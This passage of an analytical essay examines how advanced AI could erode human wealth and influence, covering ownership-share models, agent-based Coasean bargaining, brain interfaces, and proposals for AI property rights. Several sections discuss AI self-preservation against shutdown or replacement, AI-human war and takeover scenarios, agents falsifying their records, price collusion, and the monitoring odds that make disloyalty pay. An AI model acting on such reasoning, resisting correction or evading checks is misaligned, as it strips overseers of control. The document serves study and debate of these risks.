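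The comparison also fails in a way that favours the owners, because no duke had a steward who was as able as the best industrialist in England and wanted only to enrich the duke's family. Someone with a loyal superhuman agent would have the equivalent. If people owned 99% of the capital and their agents were as good as any others, those agents would found about 99% of the new firms. Davidson gave much the same reply when Kulveit raised the difficulty of indexing a changing economy. He said that AIs would invest for people, much as venture capitalists invest for the rich today, and that only fairly serious disloyalty would make this fail.

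Another participant in that discussion answered that the law can keep people from investing even if their agents are loyal. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Someone else pointed out that such rules would restrict AIs at least as much as people, and Davidson concluded that economic power would concentrate among the humans who were allowed to invest. This seems right, but Ana could still lose her share of the wealth even if humanity as a whole kept its share.

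### How fast the human share could fall

A simple model shows how much turns on small differences in growth. Divide all wealth into the part that people own and the part that they don't, and call these H and A. If A grows at a rate g, and H grows more slowly by a gap δ (delta), then after t years

H/A = (H₀/A₀) × e^(−δt)

where H₀ and A₀ are the starting amounts. The growth rate g cancels out, so only the gap matters. If people start with 99% of everything, H₀/A₀ is 99. With a gap of 2 percentage points, the ratio after 100 years is 99 × e^(−2), or about 13.4, which means that people own 13.4 parts in every 14.4.

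| Gap in yearly growth | Human share after 100 years | Time until people own half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 98% | About 920 years |
| 2 points | 93% | About 230 years |
| 5 points | 40% | About 92 years |
| 20 points | Practically nothing | About 23 years |

A larger starting share delays the decline surprisingly little. If people began with 99.9% instead of 99%, a 20-point gap would still reduce their share to half in about 35 years, though they could grow much richer in the meantime.

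Inferior investments could open a gap, for the reasons that hurt the aristocrats. Agents could also keep some of the proceeds. But a gap could appear even if every agent were loyal and chose well, because people have to live on their wealth. Davidson suggests that a government could give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. This would protect their income. But if the return was 20% and people spent all of it, their wealth wouldn't grow. Wealth whose owners reinvested everything would grow 20% a year, and people's share of the total would fall to half after about 23 years.

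The model also requires A to start above zero. If AIs own nothing and never acquire anything, people keep 100% forever. This is Davidson's basic case, and a legal ban on AI ownership would aim to preserve it. But people can lose ownership and control of wealth even if no AI steals it or earns a wage. A philanthropist could endow a foundation, put AIs in charge and instruct them to spend the income on science and reinvest the proceeds. After the philanthropist's death, no living person would receive the money or decide how to use it, even though the AIs were following their instructions. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts of this sort to receive a growing share of income.

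Even a small yearly loss can greatly reduce people's share of wealth over time. If all wealth grows at the same rate but 1% of what people own passes out of human ownership each year, people who started with all of it have half after about 69 years and 37% after a century.

The gap could close if people reinvested more of their income or governments opened private companies to small investors. A tax of 2% a year on wealth that no person owns would also cancel a 2-point gap, if governments could identify this wealth and collect the tax, which could be hard. A commenter warned Davidson that AI businesses could blur the line between investment and their own consumption, much as companies already do to reduce their taxes.

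### Would anyone honour the claims?

A share certificate has value only as far as other people, or other AIs, will honor it. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, points out that a property right is often just a row in a database kept by a state or a company, backed by the state's willingness and ability to use force. Economists usually take this for granted, but he thinks advanced AI makes it unsafe to do so.

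Davidson asked why property rights would matter more in future than they do now, since everyone already depends on them. One reply was that workers who lose their property can still earn wages. A nurse who loses her savings can go on nursing, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If everyone lived on capital, they would all be in the pensioner's position.

AIs might have their own reasons to leave human property alone. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes this case in the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026). He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They could outvote the Alaskans and defeat them in a war. But after a seizure, people in each state would wonder whether theirs was next, and they would stop working for wealth they might lose. He cites Russia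 after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that Alaskans and Russian farmers produced things. If people produced nothing, AIs could take their property and spare everyone who was still useful. Assadi answered that an AI that is useful now will later become obsolete, so it wouldn't want a rule that the useless lose everything. This argument requires AIs to expect obsolescence and to care about what happens to them afterwards. The Russian case also does little to answer Filan, because the people the state robbed were productive. Mowshowitz adds that powerful groups have often seized the wealth of weaker ones while continuing to respect each other's.

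Assadi's protection also has a drawback. He wants AIs to own property so that they have a stake in the rules, but Davidson's basic argument works because they own none. Assadi's proposal would give A in the model its starting capital. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a related proposal. When a reader asked whether AIs would soon own everything, one of the two replied that much depends on whether people stay relatively good at producing something that AIs want to buy.

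Owners could also have more than paper claims. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing out AI wealth by how much control people get over the machines:

- With a universal basic income, people get cash and influence companies only by voting for politicians.
- A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, so it can collect dividends wherever the companies move.
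- Universal basic capital gives people shares of their own, with votes attached.
- In the most extreme version, each citizen could also switch off some piece of equipment, as workers can withdraw their labour in a strike.

Trammell and Ho offer the off switch mainly as an illustration and acknowledge its dangers. They also think it may be too fatalistic to assume that support for unproductive people must collapse, since every rich country already pays for the old and the disabled. However, many taxpayers have a reason to fund pensions that AIs would lack, because they expect to grow old themselves.

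The off switch does expose a weakness in the other arrangements. Ana's votes as a shareholder would protect her only if her agent cast them loyally and the companies obeyed the result.

### Evidence that could decide it

The human share of wealth would be a poor early warning. With a 2-point gap, it would fall only from 99% to 98.8% in ten years, probably too small a drop to show up in wealth statistics. Even with a 20-point gap, people would hold 93% after ten years, but only half 13 years later.

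Economists could learn more by comparing how fast ordinary people's holdings grow, after living expenses, with how fast wealth grows in foundations and companies where AIs make the decisions and no person can claim the proceeds. If the two rates stayed close through a period of rapid automation, the aristocrats would be a bad precedent. A persistent gap would support Kulveit's argument, and its size would roughly indicate how long people had to respond.

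These figures would need tests of control alongside them, because an owner can be rich on paper but unable to use the wealth. Shareholders could instruct an AI-run company to do something that costs it money, such as paying a larger dividend or leaving a profitable market, and then check whether it complied. Courts will also have to decide who owns the earnings of an AI business whose founder is dead and whose instructions are to reinvest everything.

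## The case that personal agents give people more say

Ana's town council is deciding whether bars on her street may play music after 11 pm. The hearing is on a Tuesday afternoon, when she is working at the hospital. To affect the decision, she would have to find out about the hearing, read the proposal, swap her shift and perhaps persuade some neighbours to come too. She does none of this, and almost no one else on the street does either. The council hears from the bar owners and two retired residents.

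Optimists about personal agents argue that people have never taken part in most of the decisions that affect them, because doing so takes too much time and money. Sutskever's worry that people would stop being participants therefore doesn't apply to most decisions. A cheap and loyal agent could read every proposal, tell Ana about the two that matter to her and put her view to the council. She would give up very little participation and gain some influence.

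Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes here in a personal capacity, makes the fullest version of this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier argues that governments make so many blunt rules mainly because people can't easily find each other, say exactly what they want and agree on a deal, and that AI agents could do all of this for them.

### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could often settle conflicts over noise or pollution by paying each other, if bargaining were easy. Usually it takes too much time, effort and money to find the other people, bargain with them, and write and enforce an agreement. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs.

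Suppose an organiser wants to hold a street concert that is worth $300 to her. The noise would bother 100 neighbours, and each would need $2 to make up for it. The total harm is $200, so the concert would leave people $100 better off overall. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the organiser could pay each of them $2.50. They would each gain 50 cents and she would keep $50.

But first somebody has to knock on 100 doors, agree on a price and hand out the money.

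| Cost of bargaining with each neighbour | Total cost | What remains of the $100 gain |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $300 | Less than nothing, so there is no deal |
| $1 | $100 | Nothing |
| 5 cents | $5 | $95 |

At $3 a neighbour, the town has to apply one rule to every concert. A ban would stop this worthwhile concert, but permission would also allow one that is worth only $150 and does $200 of harm. At 5 cents a neighbour, people could tell the two apart by which organiser was willing to pay.

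If the organiser has the right to make noise, the neighbours would have to offer her more than $300 to stop. They wouldn't, because the noise costs them only $200 in total. The concert goes ahead whoever has the right, but each neighbour ends up 50 cents better off if the neighbours have it and $2 worse off if the organiser does.

### How agents would make the deal

In Krier's scheme, a deal like this would go roughly as follows:

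1. Ana's agent learns what she wants by talking to her and observing what she chooses. It might find that she tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.
2. The organiser's agent finds everyone the concert would affect and contacts their agents.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. The organiser's agent puts the money in escrow, an account that pays out automatically once both sides have kept the agreement.
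5. If the organiser still finds a way not to pay, a court makes her.

Krier's own examples are more ambitious. A delivery truck's agent sees a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents a "clean air fee" or chooses another route. A woman in labour gets through for free. A billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party has to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

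The example most relevant to people's say is a factory that wants to pollute more. Today, 10,000 scattered residents rarely organise against it, because the effort would outweigh what each of them stands to gain. Their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the pollution. However, Krier doesn't want money to decide everything. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have the agents negotiate with equal votes for each resident.

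### Neighbours who hold out

People can still bargain hard when bargaining is cheap. If 99 neighbours accept $2 each and the bargaining costs $5, the organiser could afford to pay the last neighbour up to $97, so she might claim the noise would cost her $90. If two neighbours try this, the deal collapses.

Krier suggests that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each privately tells the software the least they would accept, and the software makes the organiser one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same price for everyone. He argues that neighbours then do best by answering honestly, because overstating their minimum could prevent a deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.

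Paying everyone the same price can still reward exaggeration, because somebody's number has to set that price. Suppose an organiser needs 100 neighbours to agree. Ninety-nine would accept $2 each, but Ana needs $2.50, so the price is $2.50. If she claims to need $2.90, the deal still goes through and she gets 40 cents more. If the last neighbour were instead a parent with a newborn who really needed $5, the total harm would still be only about $200, but paying everyone $5 would cost $500. The organiser could pay the parent extra, but then everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

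Economists have proved that versions of this problem have no complete solution. The best-known result, by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, applies when a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to them. In general, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal unless somebody adds money from outside. A survey of market design, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), concludes that new technology shifts these limits instead of removing them, so the designer can only choose who bears the loss and how visible it is.

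Krier would deal with holdouts by taxing people on the price they claim and making any group that blocks a project compensate everyone who loses out as a result. That would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge the parent who really needs quiet. Someone would also need the power to collect the tax, so the bargaining would no longer be entirely voluntary.

A similar problem arises when the neighbours have to pay. Suppose the organiser has the right to make noise and her concert is worth only $150 to her. The neighbours would gain by paying her $160 to cancel it, but each would prefer the other 99 to pay. A loyal agent might well advise Ana to keep her money.

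### Who would want agents, and who would supply them

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, but say the net effect on people's welfare remains an empirical question. The paper is a chapter for a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. One of its five authors works at Amazon, a retailer that has an interest in the matter because it blocks outside agents.

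Shahidi and colleagues argue that people will want agents because an agent may make a better decision than they would, or a similar or even slightly worse one with far less effort on their part. They expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already pay a human agent or depend on a large platform, such as housing and jobs. Selling a house should be easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed while a buyer cares about dozens of things. In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier similarly says he would happily let an agent sell his records but not buy records for him.

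How much say people get depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user on many sites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is easier to use and has more information about the site, but it may steer users towards products the platform wants to sell, and they can't use it on other sites.

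The economist David Rothschild expects people to end up with their own agents. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the chapter, he says it is unsustainable for agents to keep clicking through websites like a human, as they do today. He expects consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents instead. But he warns that platforms could lock in their customers by restricting communication with outside agents.

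Agents could be cheap, since copying software costs almost nothing. But if more computing power produces better results, the price could rise with the stakes. Providers might also give agents away and make money from advertising. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that a user who is happy with a price can't tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent favoured a sponsored product.

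### Where the gains could disappear

Suppose 200 nurses want jobs at 20 hospitals, each with one vacancy. An application takes an evening, so each nurse applies to five hospitals and each hospital reads 50 applications. With agents, every nurse applies to all 20, and each hospital has 200 applications to read for the same one job. Hospitals also learn less from each application, because it no longer shows that the nurse especially wants to work there. But a nurse who applied to fewer hospitals would hurt only her own chances.

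Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that help from an algorithm with writing applications made individual job seekers more likely to be hired. They also cite employers' complaints that AI-written applications are overwhelming them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) leave open whether such congestion could erase the gains from easier searching.

The obvious remedy is to charge for each application or message, and Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to do this. But a charge is also a transaction cost. A $1 fee per offer would discourage spam but use up the entire gain from the street concert.

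Sellers could respond to agents as well. If software can compare every price, shops have more reason to make their prices hard to compare. The internet largely didn't make the same product cost the same everywhere, though many economists once expected it to. A seller that learns from Ana's agent how much she wants a flight could also charge her more for it. Sellers' agents might not compete with each other either. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent AI agents repeatedly set prices and kept them above the competitive level.

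Agents could also make better markets practical. Since 1962, economists have known how to match applicants with employers so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which is exhausting when there are thousands. Ana's agent could produce her ranking from a description of what she wants, and hospitals would no longer need to read large numbers of applications. If agents on both sides routinely asked every legal question, Ana could also learn about maternity leave without revealing that she cares about it.

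### What bargaining cannot settle

Before people can bargain over noise, someone has to decide who starts with the right. Krier says this is a political choice that agents can't make for people, and he accepts that it affects more than who pays. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute his land because he needs cash now, even if clean land is worth more to him in the long run. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it.

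He proposes starting with existing law and letting democratic politics change it. For noise, he told Justified Posteriors, a town could keep its 11 pm limit but treat it as the time when the right to decide about noise passes from the neighbour making it to Ana, who hears it. Before 11 Ana would pay her neighbour to be quiet, and after 11 the neighbour would pay her to put up with the noise.

That works less well where there is no rule yet, because easier bargaining can't resolve a disagreement about what counts as harm. One of the hosts asked who should pay whom when a colleague smells bad. Krier leaned towards the colleague's freedom because the smell does no harm, in his view, and the other host replied that it definitely harmed him.

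Krier also excludes catastrophic risks from bargaining. Nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen, so the state has to forbid some actions. It also has to enforce contracts and protect basic rights, a role he calls "framework guarantor". He proposes public vouchers for agents in case richer people's agents out-bargain everyone else's. The state itself is harder to hold to a deal because no outside court can make it keep its side. Krier's remedies, such as automated audits of public spending, need some cooperation from the people they would constrain.

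He describes all this as mostly aspirational. He expects agents to be good at managing calendars within a couple of years, but he thinks bargaining over noise would take longer because local councils would have to adopt it.

### Agents as representatives

The British government's research agency ARIA runs a programme, Scaling Trust, based on a similar idea. Its thesis, by Obadia (2026), describes agents as "faithful representatives" that continuously adjust to people's preferences and can cheaply find partners, negotiate and check that others keep their promises. Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay, so the thesis isn't fully independent support for Krier's argument.

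Representatives would need supporting systems. A neutral mediator program could receive the lowest price Ana would accept and the highest the organiser would pay, then propose a deal without revealing either number. An automated arbitrator could settle a $20 dispute too small for any lawyer to take. If residents suspected a factory of breaking its emissions agreement, an auditing program could read the company's records, report only whether it had broken the agreement, and delete everything else it had read. The same tools would also help companies fix prices in secret or a small group plan a coup.

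In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recommends AI representatives as a defence against disempowerment. He thinks they would resolve most of the problem if everyone had a capable and loyal one early enough. He would require AI developers to let outside firms train their models further. Ana could then choose a firm to align an agent with her, and the developer wouldn't have to publish a dangerous model. He calls these ideas quick guesses, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyal agents would be enough.

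The timing matters because a representative mostly helps people use the power they already have. Ana's agent can get her $2.50 from a concert organiser because the law gives her something the organiser needs. If she had no job, few savings and no right that anyone wanted to buy, even a brilliant negotiator could offer little on her behalf.

### Does this count as taking part?

If the concert deal works, the outcome depends on what Ana wants, which isn't true of most council decisions. Whether she has taken part is less clear and depends on how her agent was set up.

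| What Ana does | What she learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent infers her price from her behaviour | Nothing, unless she reads its records |
| Answers general questions about noise once a year | What she thinks about noise, but not what the agent agreed to |
| Approves or rejects the offer | Who wants the concert and what it is worth to her |
| Discusses it with her neighbours, then instructs the agent | Why other people want something different |

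Voters also only state a preference, and everyone counts voting as participation. But a voter knows what the question is, has usually heard some argument about it and chooses an answer. By that standard, Ana takes part if she approves the offer, and arguably if she sets the terms for a whole class of offers. If the agent instead works out her price from how often she closes her windows, she doesn't take part, because her preferences affect the result without her deciding anything.

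Unfortunately, the bargain may be cheap only because Ana stays out of it. Suppose the neighbours each spend two minutes reading the offer and value their time at $36 an hour. That costs $1.20 each, or $120 in total, more than the $100 they would together have gained from the concert. Rothschild suggests that agents could also open up markets in things that cost less than a cent, where involving a person would be impractical. Ana could still set the terms. If she spent an hour a year instructing her agent and it made 1,000 deals like the concert one, her time would add less than 4 cents to each.

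This arithmetic counts the time she spends only as a loss. In the slides for a talk on their chapter, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention a counterexample, an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes, an errand some people enjoy. Talking to the neighbours about a concert may likewise be part of being neighbours, and Krier agrees that habits like reciprocity are worth preserving.

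An agent could also get people more involved by asking about their preferences. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that notices a buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, and asks whether she cares about light and greenery. Rothschild thinks agents may be especially good at this, because people often don't know what they want until they get help working it out. Ana might learn more about her own views from such an agent than from a ballot paper.

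One of the podcast's hosts put the worst case to Krier, using the example of the video game *Helldivers 2*, in which citizens of a "managed democracy" fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm calculates the best policy for them. Krier agreed that this would be very undesirable. He said that if agents inferred everything and people did nothing, democracy would lose its participatory element, which he considers very important. He wants people to choose where to act for themselves, and thinks an agent could sometimes tell its user to read about an issue. His main defence of agents was that he wouldn't be going to council meetings anyway, so sending an agent wouldn't reduce his participation.

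That defence is true of Ana but perhaps not of the two retired residents who did go to the hearing. A town could test it by giving agents to the residents of some streets and not others. If the agents only stand in for people who would not have taken part anyway, regular attenders should keep coming, and some people who never came might start. If the regulars stop coming, the agents are replacing participation that already existed. The town could also ask residents what their agents had agreed to in the past month and count how many knew.

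## The case for not relying on obedient agents

Some people doubt that an arrangement in which everyone has an obedient agent would last, and they propose other ways of living alongside very capable AI. People could merge with their AIs, or developers could build AI that looks after people without taking their orders. The law could also give AI systems property of their own, so that they would have something to lose by turning on people.

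### Becoming part AI

Sutskever's reluctant solution was for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". Neuralink makes brain implants that let a person control a computer with their brain signals. The version Sutskever described to Patel would also have to carry an AI's understanding wholesale into the person's brain, so that the person would be fully involved in whatever situation the AI was in.

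A one-page report on 900 shareholder votes leaves out nearly everything that Ana's agent considered. If she understood the votes as it did, she would know why it favoured a merger and could object before it voted. That would give her back effective control and let her take part in the decision instead of hearing about it afterwards.

The link would have to be extremely fast. Suppose Ana's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and she needs ten minutes of reading to understand each one. She would have to read for about 167 hours a day. To fit that into one hour, the implant would have to work 167 times as fast as reading, and her brain would have to absorb the material at that rate. The required speed would rise in proportion to the number of decisions the agent made.

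Even with a perfect link, Ana might only understand the decisions without influencing them. If the AI part of her judges investments better than the human part, she will usually lose money when the human part overrules it. But if the human part never overrules anything, removing it would change nothing, and she is in the same precarious position as before.

The human part could still contribute by deciding what to aim for. The AI may know which merger will raise profits, but Ana has to decide whether to accept lower profits to keep a hospital open. In principle, researchers could test whether she contributes by comparing what the combined system does with what the AI does alone. But a device that can give her understanding might also give her wishes, and then it would be hard to say whose aims the researchers had found.

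Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein raise another possibility in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. If better brain-computer interfaces let people do work that AIs wanted to buy, the AIs would have a reason to invest in the interfaces. People would then have something to contribute, but the AIs' demand would largely determine which human abilities were worth improving.

### AI that cares about sentient life

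Sutskever prefers to build AI that cares about sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. Such an AI would look after Ana's safety whether or not she read her agent's reports or gave it sensible instructions.

He thinks this might be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. People seem to understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, since this is efficient. He suggests that empathy, including empathy for animals, emerges from this, and that something similar could happen in an AI. The argument is speculative, and the human example isn't wholly reassuring, since most people feel some empathy for animals and still eat them.

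Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them and later quadrillions. Eight billion people would make up less than one in a hundred sentient beings if there were a trillion sentient AIs, and about one in 125,000 if there were a quadrillion. An AI that cared equally about all sentient beings could sacrifice human interests whenever this helped enough other AIs, so it would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted people to keep some control.

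Patel's objection and Sutskever's reason for expecting AIs to care both depend on AIs being sentient. If AIs can't feel anything, they won't outnumber people among sentient beings, but there is also less reason to think that empathy would come naturally to them.

Sutskever accepted that this might not be the best criterion, but said companies should at least have it on a short list of ideas. He also said that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He worried that a sufficiently powerful system could pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results. For example, an AI devoted to preventing suffering might stop Ana from riding a motorcycle or having a risky operation that she wanted.

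He mentioned a few possible limits. People tire of one reward and go after another, so perhaps developers shouldn't build AI that pursues a single reward relentlessly. A government whose three branches constantly fight each other is also less single-minded than one without such branches. And AI companies might specialise, with one far ahead in litigation and another in some complicated part of the economy, so that no system was best at everything. Patel doubted that companies would specialise, since one whose AI could learn any job might put a copy to work on every job at once.

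An agreement to cap power would also need a way to measure it. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but a better algorithm could make the same chips far more capable.

A caring AI would do little to help people take part. In the scenario with the little report, Ana can at least dismiss her agent, but she couldn't dismiss an AI that looked after everyone according to its own judgement. She would give up formal authority in exchange for safety.

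### Giving AIs a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein assume instead that AIs will have goals people don't share. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If it shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals after it is shut down, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act quickly. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

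They illustrate the problem with a game in which each side can either attack once and for all or keep trading. A successful surprise attack is worth 10 points, and a round of trade is worth 4 points to each side. If there were only one round, each side would therefore do better by attacking, whatever the other did. But three rounds of trade are worth 12 points to each side, more than a successful attack.

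| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 2 points each | People 10, AIs 0 |
| **People trade** | People 0, AIs 10 | 12 points each |

Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks. With these numbers, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If lasting peace were worth 40 points instead of 12, a chance of just over one in 16 would be enough.

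To make this kind of trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People might, for example, offer computing power in return for a cure for cancer. They see no need to let AIs vote. They also don't think a right against being switched off would work by itself, because it would help AIs only by making people worse off, and nobody could credibly promise to keep honouring it. They would grant the trading rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a believable sign that people mean to cooperate.

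All this depends on people having something to sell. Suppose an AI could repair its own servers using an hour of computing time worth $1,000 to it. Ana would take all day to do the same job and charge $300. The AI should hire her even though it is better at the job. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can hold however capable the AI becomes.

But it doesn't guarantee Ana a living. If computing time became so cheap that the hour was worth only $1, the AI wouldn't pay her $300. And if the AI were short of energy rather than chips, and could do the repair with less energy than it takes to feed and house Ana, it would be better off without her. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

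The AIs' chance of winning a war also matters even if there is never a war. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side having a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so there is a peaceful split that both prefer. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72% from war and people would expect 8%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but any deal the AIs accepted would leave people with no more than 28%.

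People could improve their position by making war more harmful to AIs. For example, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AIs badly but people only modestly, since most ordinary computing runs on simpler chips.

### Companies run by AIs and owned by people

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a version in which people keep legal ownership. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that AIs run and identifiable people own. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

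A-corps are meant to help courts find out which AI did something. An agent may split into seventeen copies, consult another company's AI and then delete some of the copies, so there may be nobody obvious to hold responsible for any damage it causes. An A-corp's AI manager would have a digital certificate, and no action would legally count as the company's without it. The manager could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank could verify those permissions almost instantly in a public registry, which would help with the American banks' complaint that they can't tell a customer from her agent.

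The AIs would also have a reason to obey the law. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp could lose both if it broke the law. Its manager would therefore try to share control only with AIs whose goals matched its own, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. When Arbel and colleagues write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it acts in ways that tend to bring that thing about, so the argument doesn't require AIs to feel anything.

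Human ownership weakens this incentive, however. If Ana owned an A-corp whose AI had goals she didn't share, she could take all its money as dividends and close it down. Arbel and colleagues think the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let the AIs use some of the company's assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. But an AI that relies on its owner's generosity has less to lose by misbehaving than one whose property nobody can take away.

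*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes removing this uncertainty by giving AIs legal ownership of their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computing resources they need. Nobody could take these away, just as nobody can take away a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that a superintelligent AI would keep its side of the bargain partly because the same rules would protect it from other AIs.

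Such rights might make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds that courts could use fair procedures to balance an AI's rights against people's safety, as they routinely do when human rights conflict. This seems more sensible than an absolute right, but a court would have to act before the AI did any harm.

### Would this speed up the loss of human influence?

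AIs that can own property could save it and spend it on better chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk but argue that it matters only for AIs of middling power, since weak AIs remain easy to control and the strongest could defeat people whether or not the AIs had rights. They expect AIs of middling power to attack as soon as they have a good opportunity if they lack rights. Granting rights would at worst postpone the conflict, although it would be more destructive if the AIs used the time to become much stronger. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to keep records of how they use computing power.

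Giving AI agents rights, including property, is a reasonable way to prevent conflict with them if that conflict would otherwise happen. If Ana's agent is loyal, there is no conflict to prevent, and giving it property would only transfer wealth away from people. So the argument for AI rights is strongest where people can't rely on agents to be obedient.

Salib and Goldstein also expect people to unite and withdraw the rights if AIs did something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. They may be right about an attack. But if AIs instead bought a slightly larger share of the economy each year, people might never unite to withdraw the rights.

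Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that people could come out ahead even if AIs consumed half of all resources. It expects AIs to work harder and invent more if they can keep some of the proceeds, citing research that Russia's GDP rose by nearly 18% when it abolished serfdom. Suppose the economy grew at 10% a year with AI rights and 7% without them. It would be twice as large after about 25 years, so the human half would match what people would otherwise have had. But if the AIs' share rose to 90%, the economy would have to be ten times as large, which would take about 83 years. (The comparison with serfs is also shaky, since no landlord could train a serf from birth to enjoy the work.)

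Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment by asking "Compared to what?" Without A-corps, they say, there is a good chance that a few AI companies would collect most of the gains from automation. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and people could vote to keep AIs out of critical sectors or limit how large an A-corp may grow. This response addresses the worry about money better than the worry about influence, because it assumes that governments would still do what voters wanted after most of the economy's income came from AIs, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

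### If people peacefully lost their dominance

Some defenders of AI rights don't think a loss of human influence would necessarily be bad. Most other people ended up better off after Europe's aristocrats lost their dominance, and few now regret the change. Similarly, parents don't usually try to keep their children dependent forever. If AIs have experiences and interests, a world in which they flourished could be better overall even if people ran less of it.

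On this view, the law could keep people safe even if they weren't in charge, just as it already protects Ana from everyone else combined. AIs with very different goals might also profit more from trading with her than from robbing her.

Critics reply that an AI could trade openly and still cheat whenever it expected to get away with it. If a pandemic would make it richer, owning property wouldn't remove its reason to start one in secret. Defenders answer that the AI would lose too much if it were caught, which is plausible for an AI about as capable as a person but less so for one that could reliably avoid detection.

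The moral argument also depends heavily on whether AIs can feel. If they can't, people would be giving up their influence for the sake of systems that gain nothing from having it. If they can, their interests should count, but that is a reason to share the world with them, which people could do while keeping enough power to protect themselves.

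## Would agents go on serving their principals?

The case for living as an owner and the case for AI representatives both depend on Ana's agent staying loyal. A human broker looking after her savings would have several reasons to be loyal. She pays him, she can read his statements, her friends would hear about it if he cheated her, and a court could make him pay her back. He might also want her to do well.

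An AI agent has fewer of these reasons. Nobody pays it a wage, and it works because training made working its default behaviour. Its reputation mostly belongs to the company that supplies it. Ana can monitor it, but *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that agents might be able to erase or falsify their own records. The law is also hard to apply. Courts rarely hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, and if Ana's only instruction was to earn as much as possible, it is hard to say what she authorised. Kolt (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Governing AI Agents* that the law of agency and the economics of delegation together offer a robust way to approach many of these problems.

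The remaining reason for an agent to serve its principal is that it wants to, and here an AI might be better than a broker. Most people dislike work, so employers have to watch for shirking. Developers can try to design an agent that has no wish to shirk. Ana needs little other protection if that training succeeds completely, but if it only nearly succeeds, she has to check the agent's work.

### When disloyalty pays

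Suppose an agent, or the company behind it, weighs up what it would gain and lose by cheating. It will stay loyal if

p × d × L ≥ G

where p is the chance that somebody checks a particular action, d is the chance that a check detects disloyalty, L is the loss if caught and G is the gain from being disloyal. If L is 100 and G is 5, the amount of checking Ana needs depends on how good the checks are.

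| Chance that a check detects disloyalty | Share of actions to check |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 2% | Checking everything isn't enough |

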